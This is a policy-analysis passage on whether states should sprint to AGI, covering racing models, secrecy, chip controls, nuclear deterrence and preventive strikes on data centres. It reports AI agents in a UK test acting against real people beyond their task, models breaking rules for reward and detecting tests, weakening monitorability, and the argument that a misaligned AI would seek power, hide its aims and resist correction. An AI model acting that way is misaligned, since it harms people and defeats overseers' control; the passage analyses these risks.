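Emery-Xu and colleagues chose two historical cases to illustrate their model. The cases are suggestive, but neither measures how much safety a state gave up. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite programme, and the United States had a satellite in orbit within four months. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without starting a race, because its rivals didn't know how far it had got.

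A lead may become more decisive as a science matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was narrow enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. If AGI follows the same pattern, publishing who is ahead would be most dangerous when a sprint becomes feasible. This is another problem with the public gauge of the runway that Levin and Maas proposed.

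Safety can depend on how quickly each rival learns that the other has stopped, which is different from knowing how strong the other is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies whose progress could end in disaster for both. They note that the model may also apply to states. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point. If each finds out very slowly, racing until disaster strikes can become self-enforcing, because a company that stops cannot count on its rival to notice and follow in time.

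When the companies trust each other only moderately, learning quickly that a rival has stopped can backfire, because each company then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that better monitoring can therefore eliminate an early stop, and that improving it further can restore one. An inspector sent to confirm that a state had stopped would probably also learn how advanced its project was, so the visit could alarm a rival as well as reassure it.

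### What secrecy and deadlines do to safety

A state sprint would probably be more secretive than a company's project, so fewer outsiders could find its mistakes. The Soviet biological weapons programme worked in closed cities that were missing from most maps, and one of its laboratories caused an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that killed dozens of people. Rendall and colleagues add that secrecy would make it harder for the public to debate the risks of superintelligence.

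Deadlines put pressure even on people who know about a danger. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he privately urged the government to delay to allow time for more calculations and tests. The team showed that ignition was improbable, but the project went ahead with the first explosion while Teller and some colleagues were still worried.

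Devoting more computing power to safety may not make up for the time lost by racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power they put into research, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. If they kept racing but raised the share of their computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance would fall only to 53.6%.

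Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the figures. The comparison also depends on how safety research works. In the model, a year of safety research at the normal level cuts all later danger by almost two-thirds, and half of that learning takes time but no dedicated computing power. If money could buy safety knowledge as fast as it buys chips, a well-funded sprint would lose much less by hurrying.

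A sprint would also stop developers in different countries from learning from one another. In Gan's model, laboratories that published every advance immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. A secret project withholds its advances so that it can get ahead. Safety findings might still cross borders, since no state wants its rival to lose control of an AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A sprinting government would find it harder to share an AI safety technique if the technique also made models more capable, or if sharing it revealed how far the project had got.

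### Could a government run a safer project?

Governments have powers over safety that competing companies lack. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government could use them if it took direct control of AGI development. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse the training of each new model. The technical staff would report on dangerous abilities at least quarterly, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Work would stop at set checkpoints until the staff had made a positive case that it was safe to continue.

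The project would also separate the people who measure risks from the people who manage them. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

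A government's better protection against theft would help safety too, because a thief would have no obligation to keep a model's safeguards.

Merging companies would reduce the number of competitors, which makes the race safer in most versions of the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, but it could also increase enmity. If five companies in two countries had an enmity of 0.25, with µ at 1 and everyone's capability public, the model would give a 45% chance of disaster. If the companies merged into two state projects with full enmity, the chance would rise to 67%. Centralising AI development could therefore increase the danger if doing so turned a commercial contest into a struggle between great powers.

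The government that wanted to win would also write the project's safety rules, and could relax them. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development, but warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving AI to companies would. A board with legal authority would offer some protection, but Congress would have to create it before the sprint was under way, and a president who feared losing to China would have reason to oppose it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration cares much whether superintelligence would do what people want.

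In practice, a rule that stops work at a dangerous level is also useful only if someone can measure the danger, and Hastings-Woodhouse found that neither past regulation nor companies' own safety policies specified the abilities and tests precisely enough. The case for a safer state project is therefore strongest if a government sets up the board, the tests and the right to stop before it is in a hurry.

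### What competition has done at AI companies

No government is known to have built a frontier AI model in a sprint, so the best current evidence comes from companies. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compares successive versions of the safety frameworks in which AI developers promise to test for dangerous abilities and say how they will respond to any they find. Of the changes Zhu traced across twelve pairs of versions, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict standard, the developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes, including 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

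These figures fit the idea that rivalry weakens safety policy, but Zhu doesn't test whether competition caused the changes. Companies may have dropped some promises because they had learned that a test was useless. Weaker promises also don't always lead to weaker practice. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no second person checked it independently.

The heads of two leading companies have said that competition sets their pace. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he answered "I think so", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, adding that an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Executives risk little by saying this, but their answers fit the models, in which each side would slow down only if the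 others did.

A partial remedy followed on 29 September 2026, when the chip designer Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan expects the audits to reduce some risks but not to slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

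AI systems are also becoming harder to oversee. Developers often rely on a monitor, usually another AI model, to review what an AI agent does and stop it before it causes harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has been tracking the properties that make this monitoring possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This finding doesn't show that competition is the cause, but it does mean that developers may need more time for checking while rivalry gives them less.

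Government bodies have the same technical problems. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened limits on the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and was able to resume most of its work by 1 October. A public body can evidently stop when something goes wrong, but AISI was testing models rather than racing to build them, so no rival would have overtaken it during the pause.

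The technical evidence should therefore apply almost unchanged to a state sprint, because a government would be training the same kind of system. The evidence about incentives applies less directly. A government doesn't need to please customers or investors, and it could delay a product launch. But it may fear a rival's victory far more than a company fears losing sales, and it can classify evidence of its mistakes. Since greater enmity is linked to less safety in the models, there is little reason to expect a sprinting state to be more careful than a company unless it has bound itself in advance.

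### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence has three dangers. The first is that a state could lose to its rival. The second is that the race could start a war, for instance by making both sides unsure of the balance of power or by encouraging them to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. Both are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is that people could lose control of the AI, which would harm the winning state along with everyone else.

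Their argument for the third danger starts with how models are trained. Developers reward a model for what it does but don't know why it does it, so a model that behaves well in tests may be pursuing some other aim. Gaining power and resources would help with almost any aim, and so would avoiding being switched off. A superintelligence with the wrong aim could therefore resist correction even if it didn't hate people, and it might be clever enough to succeed. A race would make this more likely by leaving less time for safety research and drawing people away from it. If several states were racing, the least careful one could decide the outcome for all of them.

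Loss of control is perhaps less new than Rendall and colleagues suggest. Teller feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, destroying its makers along with their enemies. Physicists could calculate whether that would happen, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for an AI's aims, and an AI, unlike a bomb, might hide dangerous aims from the people looking for them.

Critics doubt several steps of the argument. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. This is a fair answer to the claim that the danger is unreal, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that AI could improve itself so fast that its abilities would far exceed ours. If he is right, developers would have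 more time to notice and correct a bad goal in an AI system. AI already does a growing share of AI research, which weakens his objection, but faster research doesn't prove that AI will improve that quickly.

The evidence about AI systems' aims is also incomplete. Rose Hadshar reviewed it in 2023 and concluded that it was not possible to be extremely confident that power-seeking AI was a large threat to humanity's survival, or that it was no threat. Since then, AI systems have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of a reward, and many can tell when they are being tested. These findings make the danger more plausible, but they are far from showing that a system would try to take power or could keep it.

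A state sprint might not add much to the danger, even if that danger is large, if companies are about to reach AGI anyway. A sprint would harm safety most if AGI is further off, because it could then take away years in which researchers could have worked on how to control AGI. It would also harm safety if it ended the outside testing that companies still allow.

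## Would the winner gain lasting dominance, and is a large lead safer than a close race?

The first state to build AGI would probably gain a great deal, but it would gain lasting dominance only if its AI improved very quickly and it turned that progress into military or economic power before rivals caught up. Nuclear weapons are an obstacle to military dominance, and recent leads in AI have lasted only months. The United States is still trying to stay well ahead of China, mainly by restricting Chinese access to chips. A large lead could make the race safer if the leader used it to slow down, but American companies have shown little sign of doing so.

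### From AGI to dominance

A state with AGI could run many copies of a system as capable as a skilled person. That would be very valuable, but a rival with plenty of skilled people could still compete. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the winner would need its AI to advance well beyond its rivals' capabilities, and the usual argument is that the AI would do so by improving itself. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in early 2025 that a temporary American lead might become durable because AI can eventually help build smarter AI.

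Suppose a rival follows the leader's path six months behind. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If that continues, the leader's AI can handle tasks about three times as long as the rival's. If AI then made research ten times faster, the six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. The rival would reach the same acceleration half a year later, so it would remain six months behind. It would catch up once the leader ran short of chips or useful ideas. Self-improvement therefore gives the leader a temporary advantage, and lasting dominance depends on what the leader can do before the rival catches up.

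Nobody knows how large the speed-up will be. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, far less than a tenfold speed-up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do in war. A coalition with weapons a few decades ahead of Iraq's won with very few losses. To turn a six-month lead into even a 20-year one, the leader would have to progress 40 times as fast as today throughout those six months. It would also need that progress in working weapons, which requires building factories, training troops and settling thousands of small disputes about how to use a new system. Better AI research speeds up only some of this work.

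### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence might overcome even those. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage the weapons, and improved missile defence could stop any that survived.

The political scientist James Fearon answers such claims in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat a rival's army before it could destroy the rival's cities, so size and wealth mattered a lot. A nuclear state can threaten those cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. Fearon compares the older conflicts to a wrestling match and the newer ones to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear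 war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a far larger economy, yet it can't safely invade the country or make it give up its weapons.

To change this, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts it could do either. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines at sea, launchers on the road, bombers in the air and buried weapons stores at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target.

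A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. An attacker with an independent 99.5% chance of destroying each of 200 targets would have a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 99.95% chance with each target. The outcomes might not be independent, however. A single breakthrough that exposed every submarine would make all of them easier to destroy, and a flaw in the plan would reduce the chance of success across the targets.

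The defender could also respond. Fearon suggests decoys, random movements and submarines stationed in inland waters such as Lake Baikal, where enemy ships can't hunt them. A worried state could even hide weapons on the seabed or inside its rival's territory. Russia, which fears American missile defences, has already worked on Poseidon, a long-range, autonomous torpedo powered by a nuclear reactor. To guard against hackers, a state could isolate its nuclear systems from outside networks more strictly than it does now. If hackers still disabled its communications, the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes.

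Missile defence has similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can overwhelm a defence. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a smuggled bomb. Traffickers get large amounts of drugs past border guards, and Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia.

Fearon's argument is strong against the idea that AGI would make nuclear weapons useless, but it is weaker on timing. A new kind of submarine takes years to build, while the leading state might use very advanced AI to improve its sensors in months. The defender's existing arsenal gives it some protection in the meantime, though less if the arsenal is small. Fearon also sets aside the possibility that AI could control the minds of a country's generals or leaders. He calls the power to persuade a whole population of any opinion fanciful, but admits that little could be done against it.

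He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its chances, because leaders could not test the plan and would rarely gain enough to justify the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Efforts to restore deterrence could also create new dangers. For example, designing missiles to accept no instructions after launch would protect them from hackers but make them impossible to recall.

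If Fearon is right, a state with well-protected nuclear weapons could survive coming second, which gives it less reason to sprint. That would reassure the United States and China more than the other candidates, because the Gulf states have no nuclear weapons and France is the only member of the European Union that does. The winner could also gain a lot without conquering anyone, by growing richer or winning limited conflicts. Fearon thinks that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

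### How long would a lead last?

A rival could shorten the lead by stealing the finished model. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, judged in 2025 that the leading companies were far from ready to stop skilled state hackers. A thief would still need chips to run and adapt the model. China has far fewer chips than the United States, so it could not use a stolen model on the same scale.

Rivals can also copy part of what a model can do without breaking in, by training on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, which allegedly used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a Washington think tank. One of the companies, MiniMax, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of its release.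 These figures are Anthropic's own. SCSP cautions that Chinese models' rising scores do not prove that distillation caused the rise, since Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own. A secret state project could prevent distillation by keeping its model away from the public, but spies could still steal the model.

The table's estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones come from Epoch AI; CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models; and the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports another estimate, from a joint American and British assessment, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one from a Mozilla study.

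| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models of each country, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| US and UK governments | Kimi K3's cyber abilities, July 2026 | About 6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3's overall ability, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Mozilla | Models that anyone can download, 2026 | 4 months |

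Other measures make the gap look tiny. Caixin Global (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that the best American and Chinese models are 2.7% apart, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, puts the gap at around 3%. Such percentages can mislead. For example, Epoch AI's index of AI ability has no natural zero, so a percentage difference between scores on it means little. SCSP reports scores on this index of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for the Chinese model Kimi K3. The difference is only 3%, but those five points can represent several months of work.

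A lag in months can also be measured in two ways, according to scaling01. Analysts usually measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. But how long a winner could stay ahead depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind by the first measure, but expected the fastest-improving Chinese companies to take almost nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. American companies also keep stronger models unreleased, so their real lead may be longer than public comparisons suggest. Even so, none of these estimates indicates a lead of several years.

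### What would the winner do next?

The essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks supporters of a race what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. China's leaders would then know that AGI was possible and have a good idea of how to build it, and they would probably begin a national emergency effort. The United States would have to stop them or accept that its lead was temporary.

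Gwern considers what the United States could do with a lead in AGI. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale or bomb them, but either would risk war with a nuclear power. It could share or license its AGI to placate China, which would give up much of the lead. Or it could do nothing and enjoy faster growth until China caught up. A year of 10% growth would leave the American economy only about 7% further ahead of a rival growing at 3%, which is useful but falls short of dominance.

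The United States faced this problem during the four years when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It neither gained lasting control over the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb of its own. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up. Gwern grants that an attack might in theory have preserved American supremacy, but thinks it was never going to happen. Governments tend to choose an easier stopgap when the alternative is war.

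Supporters of a race might reply that AGI could find a better plan. Gwern calls this unserious, because any workable plan may be one the government has already refused to carry out. That dismissal may be too quick, since a superintelligence might find a new way to slow a rival. But a government that sprinted for this reason would be betting on a plan that did not yet exist.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a powerful state does not serve its own interests by racing to AGI before its competitors. They doubt that the winner could dominate the losers, and they argue that racing makes catastrophe more likely because it makes nuclear conflict harder to avoid and safety research less likely to succeed. They think cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much less risk.

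Their case depends heavily on whether cooperation is possible. A government that has given up on it must choose between racing and falling behind, and even a small chance of domination by a rival could seem intolerable. But doubts that the winner would dominate should also make falling behind less frightening. If an American AGI could not overcome China's nuclear forces, a Chinese AGI would be even less likely to overcome America's much larger ones.

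### Can a leader afford to be careful?

A state might want a large lead even if it doesn't expect to dominate anyone. With a large lead, it could stop to fix a safety problem without being overtaken, which it couldn't do in a close race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, described earlier, the leader takes fewer risks as its lead grows. The American government also wants a lead but gives a different reason. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

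A state with a six-month lead can spend at most six months on extra care without falling behind. In Gan's model of the last stage before superhuman AI, the cautious route takes 51 months longer than racing. Gan's figures are rough, but they suggest that the United States would need a lead several times longer than any in the table to take the cautious route alone.

The leader may also use its lead for something other than safety. Several competing companies share the American lead. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only a month after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so a company that spent half a year on extra safety tests would fall behind another American company long before China caught up.

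Brundage offers some evidence that this pressure affects safety work. In 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He thinks better testing methods explain part of the change and competition explains some of the rest. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also let each company relax its safeguards if others do. This happened while the United States was about seven months ahead of China. A merged state project could remove the pressure from domestic rivals, but its leaders would still have to choose caution over a bigger lead.

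The trailing state may respond to a large gap by taking more risks, as in the "Subversion" case in Roussel and colleagues' model. scaling01 thinks American companies test their models more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, which may delay the American companies by about a month. This difference fits the prediction, although Chinese companies may test less for reasons unrelated to being behind.

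A lead also helps less if the methods of keeping it make the rivals more hostile. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 gave a 40% chance of disaster. If chip controls widened the lead to 0.45 but also raised enmity to 1, the chance would rise to 55%. Nobody has measured how much real controls change the lead or the enmity, so the example shows only that a wider lead can coincide with a more dangerous race.

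### Would it be safer to arrive sooner?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives another reason to move fast. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. The longer this period lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal misjudgement. In her view, governments could form stable expectations if AGI arrived sooner and they could see each other's progress.

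Kreps also thinks AGI could help prevent crises once it exists. A government could use it to estimate how a rival would react to a blockade, or what sanctions would do to its own economy. If rival governments ran similar simulations and shared some of their methods, they might misread each other less often. They would not need to hand over their models or put a single system under the United Nations.

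Kreps's historical example partly counts against her argument. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba because neither was sure of the other. But the atomic bomb arrived at the start of that period and did not end the uncertainty, and the worst crisis came 17 years later. AGI's arrival might be even less clear, because governments may disagree about whether anyone has reached it.

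Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Shortening a wait that long could remove many years of danger, but there is less to gain if AGI is only a few years off. She assumed too that governments and companies can see one another's test results and the scale of their training runs. She accepted that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress while a rival hides its own. A sprint would make this problem worse by encouraging secrecy. Her argument therefore supports openness more than speed.

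### Four years of chip controls

The United States began its main effort to widen the gap in October 2022, when it banned sales to China of AI chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design. McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls are meant to stop China from gathering enough computing power to build or run AI on a large scale. The United States and its allies also restrict China's access to the machines it needs to make advanced chips itself.

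In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened export controls by approving sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best model China could previously buy. McGuire, who supports the controls, warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

China seems to have bought far fewer than that. Bessent said in November 2026 that it had ordered few H200s while it tried to build up its own chip industry, AsiaOne reports. McGuire had thought China's earlier refusal to import the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to win approval for better chips. If so, China should have bought the H200 eagerly once Washington allowed it. The low orders suggest that Beijing also wants to stop depending on American suppliers.

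Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in foreign data centres, because the controls covered shipments of chips but not rentals. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, of illegally diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, but that Nvidia did not put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list until June 2025.

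In mid-November 2026 the administration moved against rented chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the existing limits. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes two main requirements:

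- Suppliers need a licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries, if its chips exceed a set amount of computing power.
- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the administration sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on.

The limit on computing power equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, well under 1% of what is needed to train GPT-6 Astra in 100 days, so the first requirement covers data centres far too small for the largest training runs. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, and it exempts American companies from the second requirement if they file monthly reports.

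Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule may have little effect before mid-February 2027. Stan also notes that the administration formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era measure that the government never enforced.

The older controls have probably limited China's computing power. Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls began, so without them China would probably have clearly more than its present tenth of the world's AI compute. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint. He also found that American cloud companies were investing about seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. Both facts are consistent with a chip shortage, though Chinese companies also have less money to spend.

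The controls have done less to widen the gap between models. America's advantage in chips should equal about 16 months of progress at the historical rate, yet most estimates put Chinese models only four to eight months behind. Distillation and better algorithms probably explain part of the difference, and access to American chips abroad may explain more. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire, interviewed by the Council, sees this as a sign that China increasingly relies on American technology to keep up. If he is right, the November rule should make Chinese models fall further behind during 2027. If the rule is well enforced and the gap stays the same, chips matter less than supporters of the controls believe.

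The effect on trust is harder to measure, but American officials clearly think the controls could damage relations with Beijing. ABC News reports that Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary might have delayed restrictions connected with Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The new rule came out as Trump was leaving for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. The two leaders still agreed on that trip that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, so the controls do not rule out every kind of agreement. But that promise required little of either side. China would find it far harder to agree to hold back from AGI while American controls kept it in second place.

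## Would a state attack a rival's AGI project to stop it?

An open attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI data centres is unlikely, because it could start a nuclear war and would probably only delay the project. Covert sabotage is more plausible. An open attack would be more likely if a government were convinced that its rival was about to pull far ahead, or if the two countries were already fighting, most likely over Taiwan.

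### Why promises may not reassure a declining state

War destroys things both sides want, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that one reason rivals sometimes fail to reach such a deal is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise generous terms, but it will later be able to demand better ones, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war in this way even if neither side misjudges the other.

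An attack to stop a rival's AGI project would be preventive, because it would aim to keep the rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that preventive war is usually illegal, though pre-emptive war may be legal.

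A simplified case shows the commitment problem. Two states dispute something worth 1, with a tenth of that value coming from the present period and the rest from the future. If the declining state goes to war today, it has a 0.5 chance of winning and taking everything. If it waits, that chance falls to 0.1. It loses *c* from war whether it fights now or later.

Fighting now is worth 0.5 − *c* to the declining state. To keep the peace, the rising state could offer its whole share of the present, which is worth 0.1. It can't credibly promise the future as well, because once it is stronger it will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting then. That amount is 0.9 × 0.1 − *c*, which is below zero if *c* is at least 0.1. In that case peace is worth at most 0.1 to the declining state, so it does better by attacking unless *c* exceeds 0.4. A lower *c* makes attacking even more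 attractive.

Whether attacking is worthwhile depends heavily on how fast power shifts. If it shifted more slowly, so that the present period made up three tenths of the total value, the rising state could offer up to 0.3, and attacking would be worthwhile only if *c* were below 0.2. If the present period made up half, attacking would never be worthwhile.

The size of the shift matters too. With the original tenth and a war cost of 0.2, fighting is worth 0.3 to the declining state. If its chance of winning later fell only to 0.45, peace could be worth up to 0.305, so the state would have no reason to attack.

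A rival that keeps a steady six-month lead in AI gives a state little reason to go to war. The reason could be much stronger if the rival's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, because the shift in power might be both large and fast. Leaders act on what they expect, so a mistaken forecast of an intelligence explosion could be as dangerous as a correct one.

Nuclear weapons restrain attack by raising *c*. Suppose a nuclear war would be ten times as bad as losing everything in dispute. Then a 4% chance that an attack leads to nuclear war brings *c* to 0.4. If a nuclear war would be only twice as bad, the chance has to reach 20% to bring *c* to the same level. A government that thinks losing to its rival would be just as bad as nuclear war would attack at any chance below 40%. Such a government is hard to deter, and talk of AGI as a winner-takes-all prize could make more governments think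 that way.

An attack on an AI project might leave the rival able to rebuild and more determined to win. The case leaves out this important difficulty for the attacker by treating a war as settling the matter for good.

### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

States have often faced a similar choice when a rival tried to build nuclear weapons. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to do either when the two countries had fought before, when the one seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. The United States and China fought each other in the Korean War, though that was more than seventy years ago. The other two conditions fit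 an American attack on China better than a Chinese attack on America.

The table lists some of the best-known attacks, including two that came later.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, 1943–44 | Germany lost supplies for its reactor research, though its leaders had already decided against a bomb |
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Iraq lost the reactor and began a larger, secret programme |
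| The United States bombs Iraqi nuclear sites, 1991 | Much of the programme survived until inspectors found and dismantled it |
| Israel bombs a reactor in Syria, 2007 | Syria did not rebuild it |
| Israel and the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites, 2025 | An early American assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years |

None of these targets had nuclear weapons. The nearest thing to an exception came in 1991, when Iraq, already under heavy bombardment, fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor.

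Governments have more often considered attacking a powerful rival and then held back. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, and asked whether the Soviet Union would cooperate, but China tested its first bomb in October 1964 without interference. Soviet officials considered attacking the same programme during border clashes in 1969. In 1994 the United States prepared to strike a North Korean reactor but negotiated instead. North Korea had no usable bomb, but it could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul with ordinary artillery.

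The attacks on Iran show that a preventive attack can fail to end a dispute. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and American bombers joined in nine days later. At the end of February 2026 the two countries attacked Iran again, this time killing its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, as Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* recounts. The second war may have had other aims too, but the first had evidently not settled the dispute.

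### From reactors to data centres

Iran's response in 2026 included what many believe were the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. On 1 March drones directly hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon's statement in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati network.

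*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the strikes disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. An Iranian news agency said Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because of its possible role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, but nobody outside the military knows whether the strikes affected its work. Kahn also cites the researcher Zachary Kallenborn, whose conversations with officials in many countries suggested that almost none were planning systematically for threats to such infrastructure.

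Iran's attacks on data centres are good evidence that these sites are vulnerable and that a state at war will attack them, but much weaker evidence that a state would start a war over AGI. Iran was already under attack, the data centres were in countries without nuclear weapons, and Iran was not trying to stop anyone from training a model.

An American or Chinese AI project would also be a harder target than most nuclear programmes. Bomb programmes have usually depended on a few plants that take years to replace, while AI chips are spread across many places and mostly used for other work. By the rough estimates in earlier sections, if an attacker destroyed 95% of America's AI chips, the remaining 1.6 million H100-equivalents could still complete about twelve training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's in 100 days. China could complete one after losing the same share of its chips. An attack on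 that scale would wreck a sprint that needed most of the country's chips, but research at today's level could continue.

Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and shops. A state that bombed them would disrupt these as well as its rival's AI research, and would find it hard to persuade other countries that it had acted in self-defence.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

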